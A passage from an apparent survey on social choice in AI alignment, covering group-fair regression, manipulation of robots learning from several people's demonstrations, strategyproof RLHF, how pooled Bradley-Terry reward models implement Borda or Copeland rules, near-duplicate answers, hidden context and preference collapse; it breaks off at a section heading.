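In the paper's main example, a model must use the same slope for two groups when predicting an outcome from a single variable. The best slope is 2 for the first group and 7 for the second. Compared with the baseline slope of 0, each group's best slope would reduce its average squared error by 4 points for the first group and 49 for the second. A common method, minimax regret, minimises the largest absolute gap between any group's result and its best possible result. It chooses a slope of 4.5, which gives the second group 87% of its possible improvement and the first group −56%, so the first group would be better off with the baseline. The Kalai–Smorodinsky solution is a slope of about 3.1, which gives both groups 69%. By the same arithmetic, the Nash solution would be a slope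 of about 2.6, giving the first group 92% and the second 60%.

Han and colleagues prove that their method never leaves a group worse off than under the baseline, if the baseline is one of the models it can choose. With two groups, the method also has individual monotonicity, so replacing the model with a more flexible one doesn't harm either group. With more than two, no solution can satisfy all four of Kalai and Smorodinsky's conditions, and Han and colleagues adopt Imai's version, which satisfies modified forms of them. They leave open how to compute it efficiently for many groups.

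The no-harm guarantee applies when the developer knows each group's true average error. In practice the developer estimates this error from data. The method divides by each group's possible improvement over the baseline, so the bound on mistakes caused by estimation gets looser when some group has little to gain. The bounds also don't cover models with too many parameters for the usual measures of complexity to apply, which excludes most large neural networks.

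## Learning from people who may misrepresent what they want

Han and colleagues could calculate each group's utility from the errors in a model's predictions, but a household robot has to infer its owners' preferences from what they do and say. Owners who know this can change their behaviour to influence what it infers.

### Assistance games

In an assistance game, a human and a robot receive the same reward, but at first only the human knows what earns it. The robot learns by watching the human, and then helps. Dylan Hadfield-Menell and colleagues introduced the model in 2016 under the name cooperative inverse reinforcement learning. The human has no reason to mislead the robot, because they share a goal. But the human may choose a demonstration that earns less reward than another would, if it teaches the robot more.

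Fickinger and colleagues extended the model to several humans. Each person $i$ has a private reward function $R_i$ and gives a demonstration $\tau_i$, which is a sequence of situations and actions. The robot applies some rule $g$ to all the demonstrations to decide how to behave. It tries to maximise a social welfare function of everyone's rewards, usually the sum. Each person cares only about their own reward, and so chooses the demonstration that maximises

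$$\mathbb{E}\,R_i\big(g(\tau_i, \tau_{-i})\big),$$

where $\tau_{-i}$ stands for everyone else's demonstrations. The players' goals now differ, so the game is no longer fully cooperative.

Learning from several people's demonstrations also resembles an election closely enough for Gibbard's 1978 theorem to apply. Each demonstration works like a ballot, and the robot's behaviour is the outcome. If the robot's world has finitely many situations and actions, and the task has a fixed length, only finitely many demonstrations are possible. Subject to a technical condition, the only rules that nobody can manipulate are then mixtures of rules that follow a single person's demonstration and rules that allow only two behaviours.

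Economists usually avoid such results by restricting people's preferences, using payments, or finding rules that are too hard to manipulate in practice. Fickinger and colleagues set aside the first two approaches because rewards for real tasks can be too irregular for the usual restrictions, and their robot does not exchange money with its owners. They showed that the third approach fails for a common method of learning from demonstrations.

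### Misleading a robot that copies the average

The method describes behaviour by features, such as the hours spent on each job. It assumes that people are more likely to give demonstrations that earn them more reward, and it fits one reward function to everybody's demonstrations together. At the best fit, the robot's expected features equal the average features of the demonstrations, which is called feature matching.

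Suppose that two people show the robot how many hours a week to spend in the garden. The other person shows 2 and Ben wants 6. If Ben honestly shows 6, the robot will spend 4 hours there. If he shows 10, the average is 6 and he gets exactly what he wants. In general, with $N$ people, someone who wants the robot's features to be $f$ should give a demonstration with features

$$\phi(\tau_i) = N f - \sum_{j \ne i} \phi(\tau_j).$$

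The other person can do the same. If they really want 2 hours and expect Ben to show 10, they should show as little as possible. If demonstrations must be between 0 and 10 hours, Ben shows 10, the other person shows 0, and the robot spends 5 hours in the garden. The result would be the same for any pair in which one person wants more than 5 hours and the other wants less, so the robot learns very little about what either of them wants.

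A real demonstration must also obey the rules of the robot's world. The manipulator therefore looks for the possible demonstration whose features are closest to the ideal ones. Fickinger and colleagues showed that this is a standard least-squares problem with linear constraints, which a computer can solve in time that grows only polynomially with the problem's size.

In a test of the idea on a small simulated grid with three features, one of two people valued the first two features almost equally and didn't care about the third. This person did best by demonstrating honestly when the other wanted only the first feature, but did better with a misleading demonstration when the other wanted only the third. The best demonstration therefore depended on who else was teaching the robot, as the theorem leads one to expect.

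### Giving demonstrations real consequences

So far, people have cared only about what the robot does afterwards. But someone who demonstrates a task by actually doing it also lives with the result. Fickinger and colleagues call an arrangement "collegial" if people obtain a large enough part of their reward through their own actions. Person $i$ then maximises

$$\beta R_i(\tau_i) + \mathbb{E}\,R_i\big(g(\tau_i,\tau_{-i})\big),$$

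where $\beta$ is the importance of the demonstration's direct consequences relative to the robot's later behaviour.

If rewards are whole numbers from 0 to $M$, anyone who gives a demonstration other than their best loses at least 1 point directly, and this loss is multiplied by $\beta$. They can gain at most $M$ from the robot's behaviour, so if $\beta > M$, nobody benefits from misleading the robot, whatever rule it uses. For rewards that aren't whole numbers, the condition is $\beta > M/\gamma$, where $\gamma$ is the smallest gap between anyone's best reward and their next best. The paper defines $M$ as the largest reward for a single action, but the robot could give someone that much at every step of a long task, so the argument works only if $M$ bounds the total reward over the whole task.

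Suppose that Ana, Ben and Chloe each spend some time choosing the robot's daily routine and living with it before the robot settles on one for the household. The largest utility in the original table is 10, and the smallest gap is Ben's 1 point between P and R, so the general condition is $\beta > 10$. Calculating the threshold separately for each person gives lower values. Ben would lose at least 1 point by choosing a routine other than P and could gain at most 3 from the robot's final choice, so he will be honest if $\beta$ is above 3. The thresholds for Ana and Chloe are 2 and 2.5.

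Smaller consequences still help. Fickinger and colleagues considered a plurality vote among three people and three options, with ties broken at random and each person's utilities adding up to 1. A voter has a reason to lie only when the other two votes are split between that voter's second and third choices. An honest vote then produces a three-way tie, worth 1/3 on average, while a vote for the second choice makes it win. With no direct consequences, lying pays whenever the second choice is worth more than 1/3, which is true for one-third of all possible utilities. With $\beta = 1$, the voter also receives the option they vote for, and lying pays only if

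$$2u_2 > u_1 + \tfrac13,$$

where $u_1$ and $u_2$ are the values of the first and second choices. That is true for one-ninth of possible utilities. For example, someone who values the options at 0.5, 0.4 and 0.1 would lie in an ordinary vote, since 0.4 is more than 1/3. With $\beta = 1$ they get about 0.83 from honesty and 0.8 from lying. (An earlier workshop paper by Fickinger and colleagues put the size of the reduction at one-ninth, but the calculation here gives two-ninths.)

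The simulated grid was less encouraging. There the strategic person started to demonstrate honestly only when $\beta$ was above about 100.

Fickinger and colleagues relate the idea to Tay, a chatbot that Microsoft released on Twitter in 2016. Tay learned from the people who talked to it, and within 24 hours pranksters had taught it to make racist comments. Fickinger and colleagues argue that this would not have happened if Tay had learned from people's work accounts, where offensive messages have consequences for the sender. But this deterrent differs from the one in their model. People at work avoid offensive messages whether or not they mean them, so the deterrent would also discourage honest but unpopular opinions.

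### Sharing control of the robot

The earlier workshop paper studied a simpler setting called a multi-principal bandit, after the slot machines known as one-armed bandits. People take turns operating the robot. On each turn the operator picks one of several options and receives its reward, while the robot sees only which option they picked. After everyone has had $T$ turns, the robot chooses an option itself.

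Let $R^*$ be the value of someone's favourite option and $\Delta$ the gap between it and their next best. If they pick something else on more than a share $1-\gamma$ of their turns (here $\gamma$ is a level of honesty, not a gap), they lose more than $(1-\gamma)T\Delta$, and the robot's choice can't be worth more than $R^*$ to them. Fickinger and colleagues conclude that being less than $\gamma$ honest is never worthwhile if

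$$T > \frac{R^*}{(1-\gamma)\Delta}.$$

If a person's favourite is worth 0.5 and the gap is 0.1, they pick their favourite at least 90% of the time when there are more than 50 turns, and at least half the time when there are more than 10. The robot can therefore treat each person's most frequent choice as their vote, and follow the option with the most votes.

Even when people choose honestly, this vote can miss a good compromise that is nobody's favourite, just as a random dictatorship can. The robot also doesn't maximise total welfare while people have control.

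Fickinger and colleagues therefore designed a procedure that encourages people to reveal their whole ranking. The robot carries out a person's request only if they haven't requested that option before. People who prefer to have good things sooner will ask for their favourite first, then their second choice, and so on. An option gets one point for each person who requests it first, half a point for each who requests it second, a third for each who requests it third, and so on. After each round, the robot may stop and choose an option completely at random, and the probability that it does so at some point is one-half. Otherwise, it chooses an option at the end with probability proportional to its points.

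The procedure's distortion is the worst-case ratio of the best possible total to the procedure's expected total. It grows no faster than $\sqrt{M\log M}$, where $M$ is now the number of options, while a completely random choice can have a distortion of $M$. But this bound doesn't guarantee a good result in an ordinary case. In the household, the procedure would choose P with a probability of about 31% and each of the others with a probability between 22% and 25%. The expected total is about 15.4, slightly below the 15.5 from picking a routine at random and well below Q's 17.

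### When demonstrations matter enough

The collegial condition compares the time people spend demonstrating with the time the robot spends acting on what it has learned. If the household robot will follow one routine for a year, $\beta > 3$ means that each owner must first control it for more than three years. The more useful a system is after training, the harder it is to meet the condition. A paid annotator who compares two answers on a screen usually has no stake in either, so $\beta$ is close to zero for RLHF data.

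The bounds may be too pessimistic for large groups, because they assume that one person could completely change what the robot does. If 99 people show 2 hours of gardening and one person wants 6, that person would have to show 402 hours to bring the average to 6. If no one can show more than 10 hours, they can raise the average only to 2.08. Systems that learn from many people's ordinary driving or shopping may therefore face little manipulation by individuals, although an organised group could still have an effect.

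The model also assumes that people value the robot's actions as they value their own. Someone who hates cleaning will avoid doing it, but may want the robot to do a lot of it. Their behaviour would then mislead the robot even though they are not being dishonest.

### How one annotator can change what a model learns

If annotators don't live with the consequences of their answers, the training method has to make honesty worthwhile. *Strategyproof Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Kleine Buening, Gan and colleagues, 2025) studies whether this is possible. In its model, each of $k$ annotators compares $n$ pairs of options. An annotator's reward is a weighted sum of $d$ known features, and their choices follow the Bradley–Terry model. An annotator misreports by answering as if their weights were different. The developer wants the policy with the highest average utility, assuming that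 the annotators represent the wider population.

Suppose that Ana cares only about cleaning and Chloe only about quiet. Option A provides half a unit of each. Option B provides three-quarters of a unit of cleaning and no quiet. If both answer honestly, A has a total utility of 1 and B has 0.75, so the system chooses A, which gives Ana 0.5. Now suppose Ana answers as if she disliked quiet as much as she likes cleaning. A then appears to be worth 0 to her, so its total falls to 0.5 and the system chooses B, which gives Ana 0.75.

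Maximising the smallest utility instead of the sum doesn't prevent this. If Chloe gives both features a weight of one-half, A is worth 0.5 to each of them and B is worth only 0.375 to Chloe, so the system should choose A. But the same lie makes A look worthless to Ana, so the system chooses B.

The damage can be much greater. Suppose ten annotators each value one answer at about 1 and a second answer at 0, while an eleventh values the first at 0 and the second at 0.01. The second answer has some feature that nobody cares about, such as an unusual layout. If the eleventh annotator pretends to care about that feature a great deal, the second answer can appear to be worth more than 10. The system then chooses it, and the true total value falls from about 10 to 0.01. Kleine Buening and colleagues prove that a single annotator can make the result almost as bad as the scale of people's preferences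 allows.

Annotators can exaggerate the strength of their preferences even if they only compare options. In the Bradley–Terry model, someone with a mild preference sometimes chooses the option they like less, so an annotator can make a mild preference look strong by always choosing the one they like more.

Wojtowicz and colleagues seem to reach the opposite conclusion. They show that RLHF on pooled comparisons becomes strategyproof if annotators always choose the answer they prefer and the training questions resemble the ones the system will face. The results differ because their system picks between two answers with the probabilities in the fitted model, rather than always giving the answer with the highest score. Its overall effect is the same as drawing an annotator at random for each question and copying their choice, so voting for the answer you like less can only hurt you. Kleine Buening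 and colleagues' system instead maximises the estimated total, so one exaggerated report can change the result completely.

Even in the first kind of system, the result depends on annotators choosing without noise. If Ana would honestly choose her preferred answer 73% of the time, she can gain influence by choosing it every time. This does no harm if the other 27% of her choices would have been mistakes, but if they would have shown that her preference was weak, the system loses that information.

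### The cost of ruling out manipulation

Kleine Buening and colleagues prove that, without further assumptions, any method that nobody can manipulate has a worst-case total utility of at most $1/k$ of the best possible total, where $k$ is the number of annotators. This holds however much data the method has.

The proof turns elections into training problems, so a strategyproof training method would also be a strategyproof voting rule. By Gibbard's theorem, this rule must be a mixture of rules that follow one voter and rules that allow only two outcomes. Suppose each of the $k$ annotators has a different favourite answer, worth 1 to them, but they all share the same second choice, worth 0.99 to each. Every other answer is worth almost nothing. The shared second choice has a total value of $0.99k$, but following any one annotator produces a total value of only about 1. Rules that allow two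 outcomes don't help, because when there are many possible answers, those two are unlikely to include the shared second choice.

This worst case arises only when people differ in a particular way. Wojtowicz and colleagues tested a strategyproof rule on four sets of real human choices, and it lost only a limited part of the best possible total.

### Taking the median of annotators' weights

Kleine Buening and colleagues' own method assumes more about the available policies in order to do better. It has an intimidating name, Pessimistic Median of MLEs (maximum likelihood estimates), but the steps are fairly simple:

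1. Fit a separate set of feature weights to each annotator's comparisons.
2. Work out a range of weights that is consistent with each annotator's data.
3. For each feature, take the median of the annotators' weights, and repeat this for every combination of weights within the ranges.
4. Choose the policy that does best when judged by the least favourable of these medians.

The median resists exaggeration here for the same reason as in the earlier example of evaluators rating an answer. If three annotators' weights for humour are −2, 1 and 3, the median is 1, and it would still be 1 if the first annotator reported −100.

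Taking the median weight for each feature doesn't stop people from gaining by lying when features conflict. Ana lied about quiet because she could get more cleaning only by giving up quiet. The method therefore assumes that the system can set every feature independently, anywhere between fixed limits. The best policy sets a feature to its maximum if its median weight is positive and to its minimum if that weight is negative. If the system knew everyone's reported weights exactly, and the number of annotators were odd, this would amount to a majority vote on each feature, and nobody could gain by lying.

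This assumption is hard to satisfy because an answer can't be both as detailed and as short as possible, and many disagreements about AI systems involve similar trade-offs. Kleine Buening and colleagues list restricted sets of policies as a question for future work.

In practice the system has to estimate the weights, which leaves a small incentive to misreport. Someone who slightly likes humour might exaggerate in case an estimation error makes their weight look negative. The most that an annotator can gain is of the order of

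$$\kappa_i\sqrt{d/n},$$

where $\kappa_i$ is larger when the annotator's comparisons provide less information about some of the possible policies. Four times as many comparisons halve this limit. Exaggeration of this kind doesn't weaken the method's guarantee, because it keeps the sign of each weight correct.

If the comparisons provide enough information about the best policy, the policy's shortfall from the highest possible average utility is of the order of

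$$\sqrt{d/k} + k\sqrt{d/n},$$

leaving out logarithmic factors. The first term falls as the number of annotators grows, but the second rises unless each annotator also makes more comparisons. Doubling the number of annotators requires four times as many comparisons from each to keep the second term the same, or eight times as many in total.

The first term also relies on the median being close to the average when there are many annotators. This is reasonable if people's weights are spread evenly around the average, but not if they are lopsided. If 60% of annotators give a feature a weight of 1 and 40% give it −4, the median is 1 and the average is −1, no matter how many annotators there are. The method would then follow the majority's weak preference over the minority's strong one, and total utility would be lower than if it had followed the minority. The first version of the paper, from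 March 2025, supports the method with proofs and reports no experiments.

### Payments, changing weights and effort

Another approach is to charge people for their influence. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* describes work that adapts Vickrey–Clarke–Groves (VCG) payments to the training of language models. Each person pays the total amount by which their report makes the others worse off. In the household, honest ratings select Q. Without Chloe, the robot would choose P, which is worth 14 to Ana and Ben together, while Q is worth only 7 to them. Chloe therefore pays 7 and still gains 3. If Ana exaggerates so that P wins, she gets a routine worth 7 to her but has to pay 7 for it. If she had been honest, she would have received Q, which is worth 3 to her, and paid nothing.

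This works only if people value money on the same scale as their utilities. Fickinger and colleagues point out that willingness to pay is a poor measure of utility when wealth is unequal, and Kleine Buening and colleagues consider payments impractical for many real uses. It may also seem unfair that Chloe has to pay for a night worker's ordinary sleep.

A developer can also reward honesty with future influence. *Truthful Online Preference Aggregation for LLM Fine-Tuning in Mobile Crowdsourcing* (2026) models a platform that collects feedback from the same workers over many rounds. Its aim is a weighting scheme in which honest workers gain more influence or pay than they would by lying, and the average loss per round approaches zero. An earlier design by Hao and Duan (2024) adjusts the weights to identify the most accurate annotator. That makes sense when a question has a correct answer, but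 it is unclear what accuracy would mean when annotators want different things.

Annotators may also be careless. *Mechanism Design for Alignment via Human Feedback*, by Manyika, Wooldridge and Gan, models annotators who decide how much effort to make as well as whether to be truthful. Peer-prediction schemes, which the economics survey also describes, pay people according to how their answers relate to those of others, and can reward honest opinions even when nobody can check them.

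All these incentives assume that people have a preference to report. Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026), in *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences*, argue that annotators often have none. People answer questions they have no opinion about, make up preferences on the spot, and interpret the same question differently. In an analysis of two RLHF datasets, removing the most inconsistent annotators reversed the majority's judgement of whether something was harmful for 18.6% of prompts. It also moved average ratings by more than 13 points on a 100-point scale.

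## Fitting one reward model to everyone's comparisons

Annotators who have settled preferences and report them honestly will still disagree. Fitting one Bradley–Terry model to all their comparisons resolves those disagreements by a voting rule, which under ideal conditions is the Borda count.

### The Borda theorem

The ideal conditions are that the developer has unlimited data, that people compare every pair of options equally often, and that the reward model can give each option any score at all. Let $P(y \succ z)$ be the share of comparisons in which people prefer $y$ to $z$, counting an option against itself as a tie. With $m$ options, the Borda score of $y$ is its average win rate:

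$$B(y) = \frac{1}{m}\sum_z P(y \succ z).$$

The theorem is that the fitted rewards put the options in the same order as their Borda scores.

For the proof, recall that the fit makes the recorded comparisons as likely as possible. Write $\sigma(t) = 1/(1+e^{-t})$ for the Bradley–Terry chance of winning with a lead of $t$. Raising $r(y)$ makes $y$'s wins more likely and its losses less likely, and the net effect on the log-likelihood is proportional to the sum over $z$ of $P(y \succ z) - \sigma(r(y)-r(z))$. At the best fit this sum is zero for every option, so

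$$B(y) = \frac{1}{m}\sum_z \sigma\big(r(y) - r(z)\big).$$

The model gets each option's average win rate right, though it may be wrong about individual pairs. Let $f(t)$ be the average of $\sigma(t - r(z))$ over all options $z$. The same $f$ applies to every option, and it always increases with $t$. Since $B(y) = f(r(y))$, one option has a higher Borda score than another exactly when it has a higher reward.

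If one option wins every comparison, there is no best fit, because raising its reward always improves the fit. Developers can avoid this by penalising large rewards. The penalty adds a multiple of $r(y)$ to the right-hand side, which still increases with $r(y)$, so the theorem still holds.

For the household, give each routine one point for every routine that an owner ranks below it. (The earlier election gave every option one point more per voter, which doesn't affect the order.)

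| Routine | Ana | Ben | Chloe | Borda points | Fitted reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| P | 3 | 3 | 0 | 6 | 0.53 |
| R | 1 | 2 | 2 | 5 | 0.17 |
| S | 2 | 1 | 1 | 4 | −0.17 |
| Q | 0 | 0 | 3 | 3 | −0.53 |

Two of the three owners prefer P to each of the other routines, but the fitted model predicts that P beats R 59% of the time, S 67% and Q 74%. These predictions average to the correct two-thirds.

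Ernst Zermelo found the equation for average win rates in 1929, in a paper on scoring tournaments. As Halpern and colleagues recount, Bradley and Terry rediscovered it in 1952, and others restated it over the next three decades, always assuming the Bradley–Terry model was true. Anderson and colleagues published the general link to Borda scores in 2009. Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell (2023), in *Distributional Preference Learning*, applied it to RLHF, where the model is false because people have different preferences.

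### What the rule rewards and what it ignores

Siththaranjan and colleagues show that an option's Borda score equals its percentile in each person's own ranking, averaged over people. The score therefore does not depend on how strongly anyone prefers one option to another. Chloe values Q at 10 and R at 6, and Ana values R at 4 and Q at 3, but both gaps count the same because each is one place in a ranking.

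Siththaranjan and colleagues give the example of a chatbot that advises students on college admissions. Most of its users come from high-income families and would slightly rather not read about the Pell Grant, an American aid programme for low-income students. A minority need that information to work out how they can afford college. With only two options, Borda is a majority vote, so training on pooled comparisons teaches the chatbot to leave the grant out. They add that serving whoever has the most extreme preferences could be dangerous too.

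With more than two options, the rule can also go against the majority. In an example from *Jackpot! Alignment as a Maximal Lottery* (2025), two people rank red above green above blue, and three rank blue above red above green. Red wins with 7 points to blue's 6 and green's 2, although three of the five people like blue best. Red may be a sensible compromise, since nobody ranks it last. Halpern and colleagues describe this as favouring broad acceptability over depth of support, and report the classic complaint that it gives bland answers an advantage over distinctive ones.

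The compromise can have lower average utility than another answer and also lose to it in a majority vote. Siththaranjan and colleagues construct a case with three answers. For 60% of people, X, Y and Z are worth 10, 3 and 2. For another 30% they are worth 0, 3 and 2, and for the last 10% they are worth 0, 1 and 2. X has the highest average utility, 6 against 2.8 for Y, and 60% of people prefer it to each of the others. But 40% of people prefer Y to X and 90% prefer Y to Z, so Y's average win rate is 65%, against 60% for X. Y therefore gets the highest reward, although X would get it if Z were removed from the comparisons.

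The pooled fit ranks options by average utility if people's departures from the average are independent and follow the same distribution for every option. When disagreement is concentrated on particular options, as it is with the Pell Grant, no method can reliably recover average utility from people's choices. Suppose everyone values one answer at 0. A second answer averages 1 if half of them value it at 3 and half at −1, but it averages −1 if half value it at 1 and half at −3. People's choices split evenly in both cases, so they can't be used to tell which answer is better on average.

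Borda also rewards some dishonest rankings. Chloe could bring R level with P just by ranking it above Q.

### Majority labels and Copeland's rule

Developers often collect several judgements of each pair, keep the majority's choice and discard the rest as noise. Halpern and colleagues point out that this changes the voting rule. A narrow majority and a unanimous one produce the same label, so every $P(y \succ z)$ in the theorem becomes 0 or 1 (apart from ties). An option's average win rate then depends only on how many others it beats in a majority vote. Ranking options by this number is Copeland's rule, which Arthur Copeland proposed in 1951.

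In the colour example, blue beats both red and green by 3 to 2, and red beats green by 5 to 0. Blue has two majority wins and red has one, so switching to majority labels moves blue into first place. X would likewise overtake Y. Copeland's rule always puts a Condorcet winner first, because that option wins every contest. But it ignores the size of the minority in each contest. In the household example, it gives the same order as Borda and counts P's three 2–1 wins as if they were unanimous. It also doesn't help students who need the Pell Grant.

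Collecting only one judgement of each pair has a similar effect, because a single label is always unanimous. *The Representation-Rationalizability Tradeoff in Reward Learning* reports that RLHF respects majority preferences when each pair is judged only once. It credits this result to Xiao, Shi and colleagues (2025), who wanted to explain in *Theoretical Tensions in RLHF* why RLHF works well in practice despite violating many conditions from social choice theory. However, the single recorded label may not match the majority's view. If the developer asks a randomly chosen owner to compare P with R, there is a one-in-three chance of recording Chloe's minority view. A reward model that generalises across many similar pairs, each judged by a different person, may also still average their judgements.

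In *Differential Voting*, An, Nakshbandi and Du (2026) propose choosing the voting rule deliberately by changing the loss function that the fit minimises. Their loss for Copeland's rule stops favouring a wider gap between two options once one is clearly ahead. But their consistency proof deals with one pair of options at a time, and the loss still gives a 5–0 result five times the weight of a 3–2 result, whereas Copeland's rule treats the two alike. It is therefore unclear whether the fitted order of several options would follow Copeland's rule.

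A more direct approach, which Siththaranjan and colleagues suggest, is to train a model to predict how often people prefer one answer to another, and then apply a voting rule to its predictions. The developer can switch between Borda and Copeland without retraining. This approach doesn't work for rules that need whole rankings, because pairwise totals may not show which option is the compromise. For example, if one person ranks three answers A, B, C and another ranks them C, B, A, they split evenly on every pair. Two people who rank them B, A, C and C, A, B also split evenly on every pair. The pooled comparisons are identical, even though everyone's second choice is B in the first group and A in the second.

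### Near-duplicate answers

An average win rate depends on which alternatives people happen to see. Suppose the household robot has two more routines, identical to R except that the garden work starts five minutes later in one and ten minutes later in the other. All three owners rank both copies just below R, so R gains three points from each copy, while P gains only two. Counting points as before, R now has 11 and P has 10, so R overtakes P although nobody has changed their mind about either.

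Copies can also change the result when people can't tell them apart. If the colour example includes three extra shades of blue that look the same as the first, and each tie is worth half a point per person, blue has 13.5 points and red has 13.

Copeland's rule would keep P first in the household, but adding a near-copy of an option can also change this rule's result. When the owners choose between starting with the kitchen, the garden or the laundry, each job wins one majority comparison. If a second laundry option is added and everyone ranks it just below the original, the garden and the original laundry option have two wins each, while the kitchen still has one.

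Language models make this problem likely because they tend to produce many paraphrases of a few basic answers. A developer can merge exact copies before training, but near-copies are harder to find. In *Clone-Robust AI Alignment*, Procaccia, Schiffer and Zhang (2025) require that adding an answer very similar to an existing one barely change any reward. They prove that the standard fit violates this requirement and propose a weighted fit that meets it.

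The weight $w(y)$ of an answer $y$ is the share of the space of possible answers that is closer to $y$ than to any other answer in the dataset. A comparison between $y$ and $z$ counts in proportion to $w(y)w(z)$. For example, if the space is a square with sides of length 1 and the dataset has answers at three of its corners, their weights are 0.375, 0.25 and 0.375. If a near-copy is added 0.1 away from the third answer, the two have a combined weight of 0.42, and the other weights fall only slightly, to 0.34 and 0.24. When comparisons are weighted this way, the fitted rewards follow a weighted Borda score, $\sum_z w(z)P(y \succ z)$.

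The guarantee assumes that preferences change gradually, so that people choose between two near-copies almost at random. The owners break this assumption because they all consistently rank R above its copies. If each distinct routine has a weight of one-quarter, and R shares its quarter equally with its copies, R and P both have a weighted score of 0.625, so the weights remove R's lead without restoring P's. If the owners had chosen between R and its copies at random, R's score would be about 0.54, the same as before the copies were added.

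Procaccia and colleagues tested the method on descriptions of Paris. The language model GPT-4o-mini wrote the descriptions and simulated three types of annotator, who cared to different degrees about food, art and romance. With the standard fit, romance had the highest average reward in the original dataset, but art had the highest after the researchers added near-copies. With the weighted fit, the averages stayed roughly the same. The researchers present this as one illustrative case and leave open how often near-copies cause problems in practice.

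The weights also depend on how the developer measures distance. Procaccia and colleagues used the distance between embeddings, which are lists of numbers that a language model produces to represent texts. Two answers that differ only by the word "not" may be close on such a measure but give opposite advice. The boundaries of the space also matter, because an isolated answer gets a large weight even if no model would produce it. Halpern and colleagues conclude that the developer no longer has to detect duplicates, but has to decide which answers count as close.

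### Hidden context

Siththaranjan and colleagues use "hidden context" for anything that affects people's judgements but isn't given to the reward model, such as who the annotator is, what criterion they are applying, or the day of the week. Their 2023 experiments tested what a single reward leaves out when annotators apply two different criteria.

The researchers used an Anthropic dataset in which people had compared chatbot responses. In half of the comparisons, people judged which response was more helpful and honest, and in the other half, which was more harmless. The two halves contained different kinds of prompts, so a reward model could have inferred the criterion from the prompt. To prevent this, the researchers had the language model GPT-3.5 relabel a random half of the data by the other criterion. When GPT-3.5 applied the same criterion as the original annotators, it agreed with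 them 63% of the time.

The researchers then trained reward models based on Llama-2-7B, a small open language model. They tested these models on 187 pairs of responses to jailbreaks, which are prompts designed to trick a chatbot into giving harmful answers. Each pair contained one safe response and one harmful one. The researchers also measured how often each reward model matched people's judgments about which response to an ordinary prompt was more helpful.

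| Reward model | Training data | Prefers harmful response | Helpfulness accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Single score | Helpfulness | 52.4% | 72.6% |
| Single score | Harmlessness | 3.7% | 49.5% |
| Single score | Both | 25.1% | 68.2% |
| Normal distribution, mean | Both | 30.5% | 68.4% |
| Normal distribution, 1st percentile | Both | 20.3% | 66.4% |
| Ten-value distribution, mean | Both | 32.1% | 66.2% |
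| Ten-value distribution, 1st percentile | Both | 13.4% | 66.2% |

The model trained on both kinds of data scored the harmful response higher in a quarter of cases. Siththaranjan and colleagues explain this using the Borda theorem: a harmful response can be so much more "helpful" than a refusal that it scores higher on average.

The last four rows show their alternative, distributional preference learning, which gives each response a range of possible scores instead of one. In the simpler version, each response $a$ has a normal distribution with mean $\mu_a$ and standard deviation $\sigma_a$. The probability that people prefer $a$ to $b$ is the chance that a random draw from $a$'s distribution is higher than one from $b$'s:

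$$\Pr(a \succ b) = \Phi\!\left(\frac{\mu_a - \mu_b}{\sqrt{\sigma_a^2 + \sigma_b^2}}\right),$$

where $\Phi$ is the cumulative distribution function of a standard normal variable. The other version gives probabilities to ten evenly spaced scores. More data does not necessarily make these distributions narrower, because they represent disagreement and not a shortage of evidence.

The distributions revealed the conflict without any information about which criterion produced each label. In the normal version, the responses explained 89% of the variation in scores for the helpfulness data and 77% for the harmlessness data, but only 53% for the two combined. The ten-value version showed the same pattern. Judging responses by their means was no safer than using a single score, but using the first percentile, which penalises responses that people disagree about, roughly halved the rate of harmful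 choices in the ten-value version.

A simulation showed how far a single score can depart from average utility. The options were numbers from 0 to 1. An option below 0.8 gave everyone a utility equal to its number. An option of 0.8 or more gave half the people twice its number and the other half nothing. Average utility therefore rises steadily with the number, but the learned rewards followed the Borda scores. By the theorem, the option 1 has a Borda score of only 0.55, the same as the option 0.45. The distributional method gave wide distributions to the options above 0.8.

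These experiments tested reward models, not chatbots trained with them, and the conflict was between two criteria rather than between people with different values. The method treats the two scores in a comparison as independent, although the same person judges both responses. It can therefore show that P and Q are controversial, but not that the people who like one dislike the other. Using the first percentile also comes close to giving a small minority a veto, because it reflects the worst reactions.

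### Preference collapse

The steps after reward modelling can remove minority views even if the reward model represents people's preferences perfectly. Xiao, Li and colleagues (2024), in *On the Algorithmic Bias of Aligning Large Language Models with RLHF*, imagine that 51% of people prefer one answer to another. An accurate reward model scores the first answer slightly higher, and a system that only maximises reward then gives that answer every time.

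The usual penalty for moving away from the starting model makes the outcome less extreme. If $\pi_0(y)$ is the starting model's probability of giving answer $y$, and $\beta$ is the strength of the penalty, the best policy satisfies

$$\pi(y) \propto \pi_0(y)\,e^{r(y)/\beta}.$$

Suppose the starting model gives two answers equally often, and 60% of people prefer the first. If $\beta$ is 1, the system gives the first answer 60% of the time. If $\beta$ is 0.1, it gives that answer about 98% of the time.

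The starting model's bias also affects the result. If it gives the second answer nine times as often as the first, and $\beta$ is 1, the trained system gives the first answer only 14% of the time, even though 60% of people prefer it. If the starting model almost never gives a particular answer, the trained system will almost never give it either. Xiao and colleagues call this extreme case preference collapse. They describe it as a loss of minority opinions, but under the formula a majority's preference can be lost too.

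In their experiments on Llama-2-7B and a smaller model, OPT-1.3B, the starting model usually gave one of two answers a vastly higher probability than the other, while the reward model's preferences were much more even. They suspect that this is partly because the probability of a text falls exponentially with its length. That makes the measurement hard to interpret, since a model can express the same opinion in many ways, and the odds between two particular texts are a poor measure of how often it expresses each opinion.

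Their remedy replaces the usual penalty with a bonus for varied answers, which makes the best policy proportional to $e^{r(y)}$. For the household's fitted rewards, this policy would choose P 39% of the time, R 28%, S 19% and Q 14%. When they applied the bonus directly to OPT-1.3B, the model produced nonsense, because the bonus also rewards the vast number of meaningless texts. They therefore gave it only to text that is reasonably likely under the starting model. The restricted version reduced the gap between the trained model's preferences and the reward model's by 29% for Llama-2-7B and 41% for OPT-1.3B.

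Matching the reward model in this way preserves only the disagreement that the reward model captured. It is also a poor goal for factual questions, where the less popular answer may be wrong.

Halpern and colleagues' 2026 survey cites several later studies in which training amplified majority views or made a model's answers less varied. It also describes attempts to limit these effects by optimising less aggressively against the reward. *Distortion of AI Alignment Revisited* is more reassuring about average usefulness, finding that RLHF's losses are moderate unless the training data differ greatly from what the starting model produces. Average usefulness can still be good when some people get nothing, as Chloe does with P.

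## Requiring the reward model to respect unanimous and majority preferences

If a reward model can score each option independently of the others, as the Borda theorem assumes, an option that everyone prefers to another always gets the higher reward. Real reward models compute all their scores from the same parameters, so changing one score changes others too. Halpern and colleagues explain that this can make the best-fitting model rank one option above another that every annotator prefers.

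### Rewards that share weights

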